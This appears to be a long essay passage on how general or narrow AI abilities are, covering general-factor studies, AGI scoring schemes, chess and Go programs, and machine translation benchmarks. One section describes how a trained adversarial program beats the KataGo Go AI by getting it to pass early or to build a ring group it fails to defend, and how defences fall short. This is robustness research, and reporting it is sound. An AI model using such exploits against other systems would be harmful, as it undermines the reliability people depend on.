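Krakauer tried to remove this effect. For 19 models that had scores on the same five tests, he fitted a straight line to each test's scores over time and checked whether models that beat the trend on one test also tended to beat it on the others. All ten correlations were still positive, and the first factor's share fell only from 90% to 77%. So the trend over time explains only part of the general factor.

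This correction can't remove differences between models released at the same time. If one company spends more on computing power than another, its model may score above the trend on every test. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between a model's general factor score and its number of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

Shared training data is another possible cause. Companies train their models on overlapping collections of internet text that include history, mathematics and computer code. A model that learns more from this text may improve at all three without having a general method. This resembles Thomson's explanation, with pieces of learned knowledge in place of his small processes.

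Unlike a software bundle, a language model handles all its tasks with one network. This is direct evidence that it is a general system, and much better evidence than a correlation between test scores across models. But it doesn't show whether the network uses a common method for many tasks or has learned many narrow methods, like the two paths that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to add.

### Whether the general factor is falling

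Krakauer's full data set covers 39 models, released between February 2019 and December 2025, and 14 tests. Companies had published only 42% of the possible scores, so each analysis uses far fewer models. To see how the general factor had changed, he grouped the models by release date and compared their scores on general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics and programming:

| Models released | Number of models | Average correlation | First factor's share |
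|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Krakauer's explanation is that companies first took the same approach, training larger models on more data, and later began to specialise. The last group of models includes some trained to reason at length before answering, which did especially well on hard mathematics and science.

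The fall to 64% is very weak evidence, because four models are too few for Krakauer's significance test, as he acknowledges. He ran the test on the group of seven by shuffling the scores at random, which removes any real connection between the tests. The first factor's share still reached 64% in about one shuffle in 20. With four models and four tests, random scores would give a share of around 60% on average.

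A five-test version, which adds graduate-level science, has seven models in each of the first two groups. The share falls from 92% to 77%. Krakauer regards this as a real divergence between models, but seven models per group is still a small sample. Some of the older tests had also become too easy for the best models. When every score is near 100%, the differences are mostly noise, which lowers the correlations even if the models' abilities are as closely linked as before.

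Krakauer also subtracts the general factor from the five tests. Seven of the ten remaining correlations are negative, with an average of −0.24, and he concludes that gains in one ability come with losses in another. But the subtraction would produce this result even without any trade-off. Subtracting a model's overall level leaves scores that must add up to roughly zero, so a model that is above its own average on one test must be below it on another. With five almost equally weighted tests, this makes the average correlation close to −0.25.

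The correlations that stay positive are more informative. Competition mathematics still correlates with graduate-level science, and school mathematics with programming. This suggests that some narrower groups of abilities lie beneath the general factor, as they do in people.

A larger analysis makes it unlikely that the general factor has disappeared. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variance in 156 models' scores on ten tests. Because the analysis pools all the models, the factor could still be weaker among the newest ones.

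### Scoring machines on a map of human abilities

A general factor describes how systems differ from one another and doesn't measure how capable any of them is. If every model were twice as good at everything, the correlations would stay the same. To measure how close a model comes to human ability, researchers need a list of abilities and a standard for each.

Many lists of human mental abilities come from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, the most widely used classification. The theory has three levels: general ability, or *g*, at the top, about 16 broad abilities such as fluid reasoning and visual processing in the middle, and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom. Psychologists built this hierarchy by finding groups of tests that correlate with one another more strongly than *g* alone can explain.

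Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, used it to define artificial general intelligence as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They left out abilities that depend on the body, such as touch and movement, and adapted the rest into ten domains worth ten points each. Two OpenAI models scored as follows:

| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
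|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Long-term memory storage is the ability to learn new information from experience and retain it. Both models scored zero on this because their weights stay fixed after training. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) think this is the only gap that needs a breakthrough, and expect ordinary engineering to close the others. Khoja, who helped write the definition, gives a 50% chance that a company will release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and 80% by the end of 2030.

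These scores are now old. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on their website, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, published in November 2026, still relies on the 2025 figures. Models have improved considerably since. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 153 on Epoch AI's scale in November 2025, and Claude Fable 5 scored nine points higher seven months later. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compares a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, with many proposed tests of general intelligence. It notes that researchers have no generally accepted test and have not directly evaluated the model on some of the proposed dimensions. The 57% therefore describes one model from 2025.

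The ten domains also may not be the right ones for machines. The theory's broad abilities come from how people differ, and models may differ in other ways. Ilić and Gignac expected their 12 tests to group under four of these abilities, but the scores did not fit that grouping. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), at Google DeepMind, propose their own list of ten faculties, based on research in neuroscience and cognitive science as well as psychology.

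A test may also measure a different domain from the one it is named for. Khoja and Hiscott report that leading models did worse than most people on a visual reasoning test when shown the puzzles as pictures. When the same models read descriptions of the puzzles, their scores rose by 15 to 40 points and exceeded most people's, so their low scores on the pictures were probably due in large part to weak vision rather than weak reasoning.

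### Penalising a single weak domain

*A Definition of AGI* averages scores across ten domains, so strength in one can make up for weakness in another. A model that could learn nothing new would lose at most ten points for it. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, warns that an average can hide distinctions that matter when someone later uses the result.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a stricter calculation. It uses a family of averages with an adjustable exponent p. For scores s₁ to sₙ, the average is:

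((s₁^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

When p is 1, this is the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores affect the result more. The result approaches the geometric mean (the nth root of the product of all n scores) as p approaches 0, and equals the harmonic mean when p is −1.

Suppose a system scores 90 out of 100 in nine domains and only 1 in the tenth. Its ordinary average is 81. Its harmonic mean is 10/(9/90 + 1/1), or about 9. Raising the weak domain from 1 to 10 hardly changes the ordinary average but has a large effect on the other two:

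| Score in the weak domain | Ordinary average | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 57 | 9 |
| 10 | 82 | 72 | 50 |
| 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |

Fourati's final score averages the results for all values of p between −1 and 1. This lowers GPT-4's score from 27% to 7% and GPT-5's from 58% to 24%. (The 58% comes from slightly different domain scores for GPT-5.) Fourati also simulates raising GPT-5's long-term memory storage from 0 to 30 out of 100. This would raise the ordinary average by only three points, but according to the formula, it would raise the geometric mean from 16 to about 55.

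The stricter scores are very sensitive to how one treats a zero. A geometric mean with any zero in it is zero, so Fourati replaces each zero with a tiny positive number, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16. Replacing the zero with one point out of 100 would give about 39 without any improvement in the model's memory.

Fourati justifies the penalty by arguing that abilities depend on one another, so a complex system is limited by its weakest part. This is true of many jobs. An assistant that forgets every conversation would manage a long project poorly, however good it is at mathematics. But the argument is less convincing when applied to a test of general intelligence. A blind mathematician might score zero for visual processing, which would bring her harmonic mean close to zero, and hardly anyone would conclude that she lacked a full mind.

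The measure rewards even scores across domains, although Fourati calls it "coherence-based". Ten unconnected programs, each scoring 90 in its own domain, would get 90 on every one of these averages. Some of the tests, such as answering questions about a long video, require a system to combine abilities, and the collection might fail those. But the formula itself would not penalise the collection for being unable to use what one program had learned to correct another.

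## Programs built for one game: chess and Go

If a program does one task better than anyone and can do nothing else, the task has a narrow solution. For decades, many researchers expected chess to reveal more than that about human thought. In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual activity. Their own program, designed to imitate grandmasters, took more than an hour per move, according to *Computer Chess* in Dr. Dobb's, a programming magazine. Simon had forecast in 1957 that a computer would beat the world's best player within ten years. When none did, he said he had expected more researchers to work on the problem.

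In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter predicted that no program that could only play chess would ever beat everyone. He thought a program that good would have general intelligence, and might turn down a game because it was bored with chess and wanted to talk about poetry. He believed this because he thought real intelligence depends on being able to step outside a system and look at it as a whole, and that a program with this ability would not use it only for chess.

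### Minimax and alpha–beta pruning

Most chess programs have relied on search. A program lists its legal moves, the opponent's replies to each, its own replies to those, and so on. It can rarely follow every line to the end of the game, so it stops at some depth and scores the positions it has reached, using a rule called an evaluation function. A very simple one adds up the values of the program's pieces, counting a pawn as 1 and a queen as 9, and subtracts the opponent's total.

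Suppose White has three possible moves, and Black has three replies to each. The scores below are in pawns, and positive numbers favour White:

| White's move | Black's first reply | Second reply | Third reply | Value to White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +3 | +1 | +4 | +1 |
| B | −2 | +6 | +5 | −2 |
| C | +2 | 0 | +7 | 0 |

Black will choose the reply with the lowest score, so each of White's moves is worth only the lowest number in its row. White should play A. Move B can lead to +6 only if Black makes a mistake. In a deeper tree, the program works upwards from the last positions, taking the lowest score wherever Black moves and the highest wherever White moves. This procedure is called minimax.

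Alpha–beta pruning finds the same move with less work. If the program goes through the table row by row, from left to right, it first scores all three replies to A and finds that White can get at least +1. Black's first reply to B scores −2, so B can't be worth more than −2, and the program skips the other two replies. The first reply to C scores +2, which is better than +1, so the program goes on. The second scores 0, so C is worth at most 0 and the program skips the third, having scored six positions instead of nine.

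The saving depends on the order in which alpha–beta examines the moves. If it had examined Black's best reply to C first, it would have needed to score only five positions. With b moves in every position and an even depth d, minimax scores b^d positions, while alpha–beta scores only 2b^(d/2) − 1 in the best case. Chess has about 35 moves per position, so at a depth of 8, minimax scores about 2 × 10^12 positions and alpha–beta about 3 × 10^6. A computer that scored a million positions a second would need 26 days for minimax and three seconds for alpha–beta. Real programs get only part of this saving because they can't always identify the best move before searching.

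Stopping at a fixed depth also causes mistakes. If the search ends just after White's queen takes a pawn, the evaluation function may show White a pawn ahead, even though Black can take the queen on the next move. Dr. Dobb's credits Hans Berliner, a programmer and correspondence chess world champion, with the first rigorous account of this "horizon effect". Programmers reduce it by continuing the search while captures are still available.

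The search consists entirely of listing moves and comparing numbers, which is as mechanical as Dennett required. Most of the program's information about good chess is in the evaluation function.

### Deep Blue

IBM's Deep Blue combined this kind of search with hardware built for chess. The 1997 version had 480 special chips that could each generate moves and score positions. Epstein, a computer scientist who reviewed game-playing programs in 1999, writes that the chips let Deep Blue evaluate 50 to 100 billion moves in three minutes, and sometimes look more than 30 turns ahead, counting each player's turn separately. The evaluation function covered about 8,000 features, such as king safety and whether a rook had a clear file. Deep Blue also had a library of openings and a table of every position with five or fewer pieces.

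Garry Kasparov, the world champion, beat Deep Blue in 1996. IBM's team then added a great deal of grandmasters' knowledge to the program, and in May 1997 it won a six-game rematch 3½ to 2½.

Between the two matches, Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, wrote in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* that Deep Blue had already disproved Hofstadter's prediction, because it was nearly good enough to beat anyone and had been built on "the narrowest possible principles". The program couldn't even answer simple questions about chess, such as what checkmate is, or whether a bishop on a black square will ever stand on a white one.

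But Davis also agreed with Hofstadter on a deeper point, that it matters whether a reasoner can step back from its task. Kasparov won in 1996 by stepping back from the game, working out where the program was weak and exploiting it. Davis thought a later program might be too strong for this, but that a reasoner who can step back would still be far more adaptable than one who can't. Deep Blue's win in 1997 supported his caution about chess, but it didn't test his claim about adaptability, because Deep Blue only had to play chess.

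### How people play chess

The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot studied how strong chess players think. In one kind of experiment, players saw a position from a real game for five to ten seconds and then had to set it up from memory. Max Euwe, a former world champion, could do this perfectly with about 25 pieces on the board, while weaker players made more mistakes. When the experimenters arranged the pieces at random, players at every level did badly, so the masters' advantage was not a better general memory.

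In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon proposed that experts have this advantage because they recognise "chunks", familiar arrangements of several pieces. Someone who sees 25 pieces as seven chunks has much less to remember, but randomly placed pieces form few chunks. Chase and Simon thought players also associate chunks with suitable moves, so a master often thinks of a good move before calculating anything.

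According to Epstein, chess experts consider only a few moves and rarely look more than eight or nine half-moves ahead. De Groot found no measurable difference between the searches of experts and amateurs. Later studies found differences that pattern recognition does not fully explain. Experts seem to combine recognition with a little well-directed search.

Kasparov and Deep Blue therefore did the same task by very different methods. Deep Blue supports the task claim for chess, but it gives no support to the human claim. (It might not even show that chess is hard, since the computer scientist Yann LeCun argues that people are simply bad at it.)

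People's skill at chess could still be narrow. A memory for positions that fails when the pieces are placed at random is quite specialised, and a large store of patterns with moves attached might be a kind of algorithm. The memory experiments don't show how much players rely on other abilities. If Davis is right about the 1996 match, Kasparov also reasoned about his opponent, an ability he presumably didn't acquire only from chess.

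### AlphaZero and the limits of its generality

Deep Blue's approach did not work for Go. Players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid and capture a group by occupying all the empty points next to it. By Epstein's figures, Go has about 250 moves per position, so looking four half-moves ahead means scoring about 3.9 billion positions, compared with 1.5 million in chess. It was also very hard to write an evaluation function, because all stones are alike and a stone's importance depends on the stones around it.

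DeepMind's AlphaGo, which learned partly from records of human games, beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016. In 2017, AlphaZero learned Go, chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, using the same procedure for each and no human games.

*ResTNet* (Wu, Wu et al., 2024) describes how AlphaZero learns. A neural network takes in a position and outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of the chance of winning. A search then explores possible continuations, concentrating on moves that the network rates highly or that have turned out well so far. The program uses this search to play many games against itself. Training adjusts the network to bring its probabilities closer to the search results and its estimates closer to the games' actual outcomes. The improved network then makes the next round of searches better.

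For example, the network might at first give a queen sacrifice a probability of 5%. If the search finds that the sacrifice usually wins, it might spend 60% of its effort on it. Training then moves the network's 5% towards 60%, so in similar positions the search will look at the sacrifice much sooner. The network gradually learns to suggest immediately the moves that previously took a long search to find, a little like a master recognising good moves.

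AlphaZero's learning procedure is much more general than Deep Blue's evaluation function, but it produced three specialised systems. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and the chess network can't play Go. Generality within board games was not entirely new, because Epstein describes an earlier program, Hoyle, that learned 18 simpler board games once it had the rules.

The method also needs exact rules, so that the program can play a huge number of practice games and determine who won each one. Nobody can write such rules for planning a dinner. But AlphaZero shows that one learning procedure can produce several narrow skills without anyone designing each of them. This fits Erdil's suggestion that the human genome specifies a way of learning instead of a finished algorithm for every ability.

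### Beating a superhuman Go program

KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learns much as AlphaZero does. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, looked for its weaknesses by training another program, the "adversary", to beat it. The adversary played repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo. It could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to the numbers inside the network.

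Their first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. Training the adversary took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The researchers blocked this trick, which depended on a scoring technicality, by forbidding KataGo to pass until passing was safe.

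The researchers then trained a second adversary against the protected version. This one won through play on the board itself, by getting KataGo to build a ring-shaped group of stones and then slowly surrounding it. KataGo treated the group as safe until it was too late to save it. Against the protected version, the adversary won all 1,048 games when KataGo did not search, and 95.7% when KataGo used 4,096 "visits" per move, a measure of how much it searches. That much search makes KataGo far stronger than any person. Against the unprotected version, the adversary still won 72% of its games when KataGo used 10 million visits per move.

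KataGo beats professional Go players but loses to the adversary, a program that otherwise plays so badly that amateurs can beat it. People can also learn the ring trick and use it against KataGo and other strong programs without a computer's help.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

1. KataGo's developers added positions with ring-shaped groups to its training games.
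2. The researchers put a copy of KataGo through nine rounds in which an adversary learned to attack and the copy learned to resist.
3. They trained a new program with a vision transformer, a type of network that uses attention, in case the usual design was too focused on small areas of the board.

The defended programs usually beat the adversaries they had trained against. But the researchers then trained new adversaries, which won often:

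| Program under attack | Visits per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023, with added positions | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, with more added positions | 65,536 | 56% |
| Copy of KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All four adversaries in the table used some version of the ring trick. Another adversary used a new attack, which got the December 2023 version to give away two stones for nothing, and won 91% of games against it at 512 visits. The defences did make some attacks harder. One new adversary beat the nine-round copy 81% of the time at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096 visits.

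Wu and colleagues had more success with a network that mixes the two designs. In games started from 24 set positions containing rings, the original adversary's success rate was 70% against an ordinary network and 24% against the mixed one. However, they did not train a new adversary against the mixed network, and new adversaries had defeated the other defences. Nobody appears to have published a defence since then that withstands them.

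KataGo lacks a general understanding of the simple fact that players can capture a ring of stones like any other group. Tseng and colleagues note that people can easily explain to a beginner how to defend against the attack. Once a person understands the point, small changes in the ring's shape don't matter much. KataGo had many examples to learn from, but what it learned did not carry over well to new shapes.

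This doesn't show that a narrow program could never learn it, or that a general one would. Tseng and colleagues point out that adversarial inputs can also make language models fail badly. The comparison with people is a little unfair too, since nobody can play millions of games against an unchanging copy of a professional. A person would notice the trick after losing to it a few times, while KataGo doesn't learn between games unless its developers retrain it. Still, Hofstadter's prediction required a program that could beat "anyone", and KataGo loses to amateurs who know the trick. People found the limits of its skill by studying it from outside, much as Kasparov did with Deep Blue.

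The best human Go players remain well behind the best programs in even games. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 in Seoul in July 2026 with a two-stone handicap. He had spent months studying the program. The handicap gave him an estimated 18-point lead before the first move, and he won the last game by 11.5 points. According to Son's *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*, Shin chose the handicap because people can't beat AI in an even game. His wins seem to have come from careful, ordinary Go. Some analysts had thought he would need six stones, so the gap may be smaller than many people believed.

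### Language models at the chessboard

Hofstadter expected that a program that mastered chess would also be able to talk about poetry. General language models can now play chess and talk about poetry, but they play chess much worse than programs that only play chess.

Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, had several models play 32 games each against chess programs of different strengths. They expressed the results on the rating scale of Lichess, a chess website. They also built their own model, Queen, by connecting a small language model to a network from the chess program Leela. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026) gives the rating of the Leela network on its own:

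| Player | Rating |
|---|---|
| Leela's network, without search | 2987 |
| Median grandmaster | 2730 |
| Queen | 2697 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2201 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2071 |

By the standard formula for such ratings, Gemini 3.1 Pro would score only about one point in every 93 games against Leela's network, even though the network plays without looking ahead. The study did not include newer general models, such as GPT-6 Astra, which may play better.

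The specialised programs are still improving too. Stockfish 19, the latest version of the leading chess program, rated up to 44 points higher than its predecessor in its developers' tests. It still searches, but a neural network has replaced the handwritten evaluation function. The developers train this network on positions scored by a Leela network.

Other tests give language models much lower ratings. *LLM CHESS* (2025) put the best model it tested, OpenAI's o3, at about 758 on a different scale. *ChessArena* (2026) reports that none of 13 models could beat a program that plays like a human amateur, and that some lost to random moves. Some of the difference comes from testing older models, but the set-up also matters. *ChessBench* (2026) found that even recent models lose track of where the pieces are and attempt illegal moves, and that they play much better when something else keeps track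 of the board for them. A model working only from a list of moves is in the position of someone playing blindfold, which many competent people can't do for a whole game, although *ChessBench* treats these errors as a failing that no competent person shares.

In *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, Kelly (2026) argues that language models play more like people than like Stockfish, because they use pattern recognition to narrow down which moves to consider. Kelly, a product manager at Google DeepMind, cites the models' written reasoning, which mentions ideas that human players use, such as king safety. This evidence is suggestive but fairly weak, because a model's account of its method can be wrong. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, gave a familiar account of how it had added 36 and 59, but it had used a different method.

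Queen is a small test of what happens when engineers join two specialists. Leela's network plays superbly but can't explain anything, and the language model writes well but knows little about chess. Bhaskar and colleagues left both parts unchanged at first and trained only the connections between them, using questions such as which pieces could give check. After this training and some examples of explained moves, the combination had a rating of 1782. When the researchers skipped the questions, it lost every game, although both specialists were still there. It also lost every game when they kept the questions but replaced Leela's network with a written description of the board. (Novaknown's headline figure of 514 comes from this early stage, and is simply the rating for losing all 32 games.)

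So joining the two parts was difficult and essential, as Fodor would have expected, but it didn't require a general mind. The researchers knew in advance which parts they wanted to connect and what information had to pass between them. Maria's brain can't have that kind of information before she hears about the bridge.

Queen reached 2697 after seven further rounds of training on the positions that its own best moves led to. Its explanations remained weaker than its play. GPT-5.6 Sol graded explanations out of 5 for their use of chess ideas, giving Queen's 2.76 and its own 3.61. The grader may have favoured its own style, but Bhaskar and colleagues accept that Queen sometimes describes patterns that aren't on the board. Davis complained that Deep Blue couldn't say what checkmate was. That complaint no longer applies to every strong chess program, though playing well and explaining well are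 still partly separate skills.

Hofstadter gave up his prediction when Deep Blue won its first game against Kasparov in 1996. He said he used to think chess required thought and now realised that it didn't. Kasparov could still be a deep thinker, he said, but a machine could get the same result without deep thought, as an aeroplane flies without flapping its wings. This is a fair description of Deep Blue. Hofstadter was in effect accepting the task claim for chess and rejecting the human claim. He then named music and literature as harder tests, and said it would be terrible if a computer produced either at an artistic level.

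He was at first unimpressed by language models. In 2022 he and a colleague, David Bender, asked GPT-3 when the Golden Gate Bridge had been carried across Egypt for the second time, and it gave a date. A year later, after seeing what newer models could do, he said in an interview that some of his most basic beliefs about minds were collapsing and that he was frightened machines would soon eclipse people.

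## Translation and pronoun resolution, once thought to need full understanding

Hofstadter's prediction about chess was mostly a hunch, but sceptics about machine translation had an argument, which the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel published when many researchers were optimistic. In 1954 IBM and Georgetown University had shown the press a program that translated Russian into English. It had only 250 words and six grammar rules, but according to Hutchins's *The first public demonstration of machine translation*, it raised hopes of high-quality automatic translation in the near future.

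### The box in the pen

Bar-Hillel (1960), in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, describes a boy called John who is looking for his toy box and is very happy when he finally finds it. The story includes the sentence "The box was in the pen."

The pen is a playpen. Many languages use a different word for the kind of pen that people write with, so a translator has to choose. French, for example, could have *parc* for the playpen and *stylo* for the writing pen. Readers make the choice without noticing it, but Bar-Hillel claimed that no "existing or imaginable" program could. His argument goes roughly as follows:

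1. Grammar and a dictionary leave both meanings of "pen" open.
2. Readers choose the playpen because they know that a toy box is too big to go inside a writing pen and small enough to go inside a playpen.
3. A machine would need the same knowledge, and other sentences would need other knowledge, so it would need a "universal encyclopedia" as well as a dictionary.
4. The facts that people know have no limit. Anyone who knows that a room contains exactly eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on.
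5. People infer such facts when they need them, and nobody had seriously proposed a way to make a machine draw the same inferences in the same circumstances.

Bar-Hillel concluded that fully automatic, high-quality translation was impossible for the foreseeable future. Bar-Hillel (1962) went further, writing that machines working alone would never translate nearly as well as qualified translators, even on scientific texts. Oettinger (1963), another researcher in the field, broadly agreed with the critique.

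Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum had started much of the research, had hoped that looking at enough words on either side of an ambiguous word would make its meaning clear. Bar-Hillel replied that this works only for intelligent readers. He also pointed out that "The pen was in the inkstand" and "The inkstand was in the pen" contain the same words, but "pen" means something different in each.

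Bar-Hillel accepted that such sentences might be rare, but if they turn up at all, someone has to check the machine's work. He also warned that progress could look greater than it was. A 20-word Russian sentence might have tens of thousands of possible English versions. If a program settles all but four words, and each of those has three possible translations, only 81 versions (3⁴) remain. He thought the remaining work would take many times the effort already spent, and that a program could never do some of it.

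Much of this was correct. Readers do need to know about sizes, and the number of facts people know is unlimited. But a short procedure can cover an unlimited number of facts. A machine that can compare two numbers can answer every question in the series about chairs. The false premise was that a machine could have the knowledge only if someone compiled it as an encyclopedia and worked out a scheme for using it. People had already written a great deal about children, toys and furniture for other reasons, and a network trained to predict this text can learn a lot about which things fit inside others.

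### Four ways to translate the sentence

The earliest systems used dictionaries and handwritten rules. The dictionary would list both *parc* and *stylo*, and a programmer would have to write a rule for choosing between them. "Use *parc* after 'in the'" works for the toy box but fails for "The ink was in the pen." A rule about sizes would exclude the writing pen for the box, but ink would fit in a playpen too, so the programmer would need another rule for ink. A few researchers still work this way. The conference programme in Machine Translate's *WMT26* includes a system for Northern Sámi and English built from dictionaries and rules.

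From around 1990, researchers increasingly had computers translate by using statistics from existing texts instead. A phrase-based system goes through millions of sentences with their human translations and records how often each short phrase was translated in each way. To choose a translation, it multiplies this frequency by a measure of how common the resulting French is. Suppose translators used *stylo* (a writing pen) for "pen" 95% of the time and *parc* (a playpen) 5% of the time. If French texts mention boxes in a *parc* ten times as often as boxes in a *stylo*, *stylo* scores 0.95 × 1, or 0.95, and *parc* scores 0.05 × 10, or 0.5, so the system wrongly chooses *stylo*. If they mention them 30 times as often, *parc* scores 1.5 and the system correctly chooses it. The system has a decent chance of being right, but it doesn't use the mention of toys two sentences earlier.

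Neural networks trained only for translation replaced the tables of phrases in the mid-2010s. One part of the network turns the source sentence into lists of numbers, and another produces the translation one word at a time. "Box", "in" and "pen" could now affect one another wherever they were in the sentence, and their order mattered, so the network could learn to treat the two inkstand sentences differently. But it could learn about playpens only from translated texts. These networks also usually worked on one sentence at a time, so they could not use the fact that the box belonged to a child.

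A general language model learns from a much wider range of text, most of which nobody has translated. Given the whole story, it can use the details about the boy, the toys and the search, along with anything it has learned about playpens, to interpret "pen". This is close to Weaver's idea of using the surrounding words, except that those words help only because the model has learned from a vast number of other documents. Bar-Hillel's sentence is now too famous to be a good test. A better test would be a new story in which a missing ink cartridge turns up in a pen, next to a toddler.

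Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2024) wrote in the subtitle of *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* that the era of language models had arrived but translation was "Not Solved Yet". A year later, all but one of the outside entries to the same evaluation used language models.

### What human judges found in 2025 and 2026

The evaluation is part of the annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT). *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports how 60 systems performed on a test that deliberately included difficult texts. For 14 language pairs, bilingual judges marked the errors in each translation and gave it a score out of 100. For two more pairs, a formula turned the marked errors into a score.

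Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general model, was the best or joint best machine in 14 of the 16 language pairs. Human translations were in the top group for only six of the 15 pairs that had them. The table compares Gemini with two kinds of specialised system: language models that developers had trained further for translation, and NLLB, a network trained only to translate.

| From English into | Human translator | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Best language model tuned for translation | NLLB |
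|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhojpuri | 92.6 | 94.9 | 91.1 | 75.6 |
| Serbian | 88.7 | 94.2 | 92.2 | 53.5 |
| Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 | 63.2 | 24.1 |
| Chinese | 82.1 | 83.8 | 88.4 | not judged |
| Russian | 70.5 | 83.4 | 80.2 | not judged |

NLLB was far behind in all three languages in which people judged it. Its narrow training may not explain the whole gap, because it is also an older and fairly small network, with 3.3 billion parameters. But the tuned models in the table are not enormous either. The one that did best in Serbian, Icelandic and Russian has 7 billion parameters. The one that did best in Bhojpuri and Chinese has 14 billion, and in Chinese it beat every general model. So the best specialised translators were general models that developers had specialised afterwards.

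Professionals produced the human translations, but Kocmi and colleagues note that these may not have received as much editing as a published book or a sworn translation. The judges may also have had their own preferences in style.

Systems did badly in some languages. In Egyptian Arabic, GPT-4.1 scored 77.0, just behind the human translator's 78.5, but several models tuned for translation scored below 5. Systems tended to write Modern Standard Arabic instead. In Maasai, an East African language, Gemini scored 9.8, and many systems produced Swahili, which belongs to a different language family. But the human translator scored only 9.6, and the judges' scores for the same Maasai translations correlated at just 0.17, so the judging may have been faulty too.

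Human translators did better in 2026. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) recalculated the human judges' scores for 16 language pairs, and translations that people had made from scratch had the highest average. But only six of the pairs had human translations, and judges scored different systems on different passages, so the overall ranking is only a rough guide. The organisers had also broadened the task by attaching instructions to each text, such as to use formal language, and treating failure to follow them as a translation error (WMT26, 2026).

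*In the Blind* also contains a more careful comparison of general and specialised models. For each document, Kanojia and colleagues had a program choose among translations by seven models. Their entry scored 81.4 where the program chose GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, within about two points of the six strongest systems on the same passages. It scored 65.2 where the program chose one of five smaller models, which they describe as specialised for translation, and was at least 14 points behind all six. Gemini's own entry scored about the same on both groups of passages, so the second group was no harder.

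The program chose badly because it relied on an automatic measure of quality. Such measures can also score fluent text in the wrong language higher than a correct translation. In an early version of the system, 54 of the 198 translations chosen for Kazakh were in another language, nearly always Russian. The final version penalised translations in the wrong language, but it still often chose worse translations when better ones were available. Any collection of specialised solvers must also choose between answers.

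The strongest systems often use general models for that job as well. In *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) have language models write a series of drafts, each meant to improve on the last. Language models then compare the drafts in pairs and vote for the best.

But language models do not always judge as people do. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) describes an AI judge that gave translations people had made from scratch an average rank of 13.3, well below many machines. This is a reason to be cautious about scores like those in *North Small Translate* (Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues, 2026). On the 2026 texts, an AI judge gave Google Translate 68.2, DeepL's newest service 81.4, and the translation model from the researchers' own company 83.6.

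The result can also depend on which quality people measure. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) re-examined translations from 2024 and found that machines had overtaken the human translator in accuracy, but evaluation methods differed in how they ranked the systems.

Spoken texts were the hardest to translate in 2025, probably because the automatic transcripts contained mistakes. Many easier tests no longer separate the leading systems. *HardMTBench* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that 22 systems scored within eight points of one another on a standard Chinese–English test, and proposes harder texts from finance, healthcare, law and science. Bar-Hillel had thought the kind of ambiguity he described would be uncommon in some scientific writing.

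### The Winograd Schema Challenge

Knowledge of sizes also determines what "it" refers to in these two sentences:

- The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big.
- The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too small.

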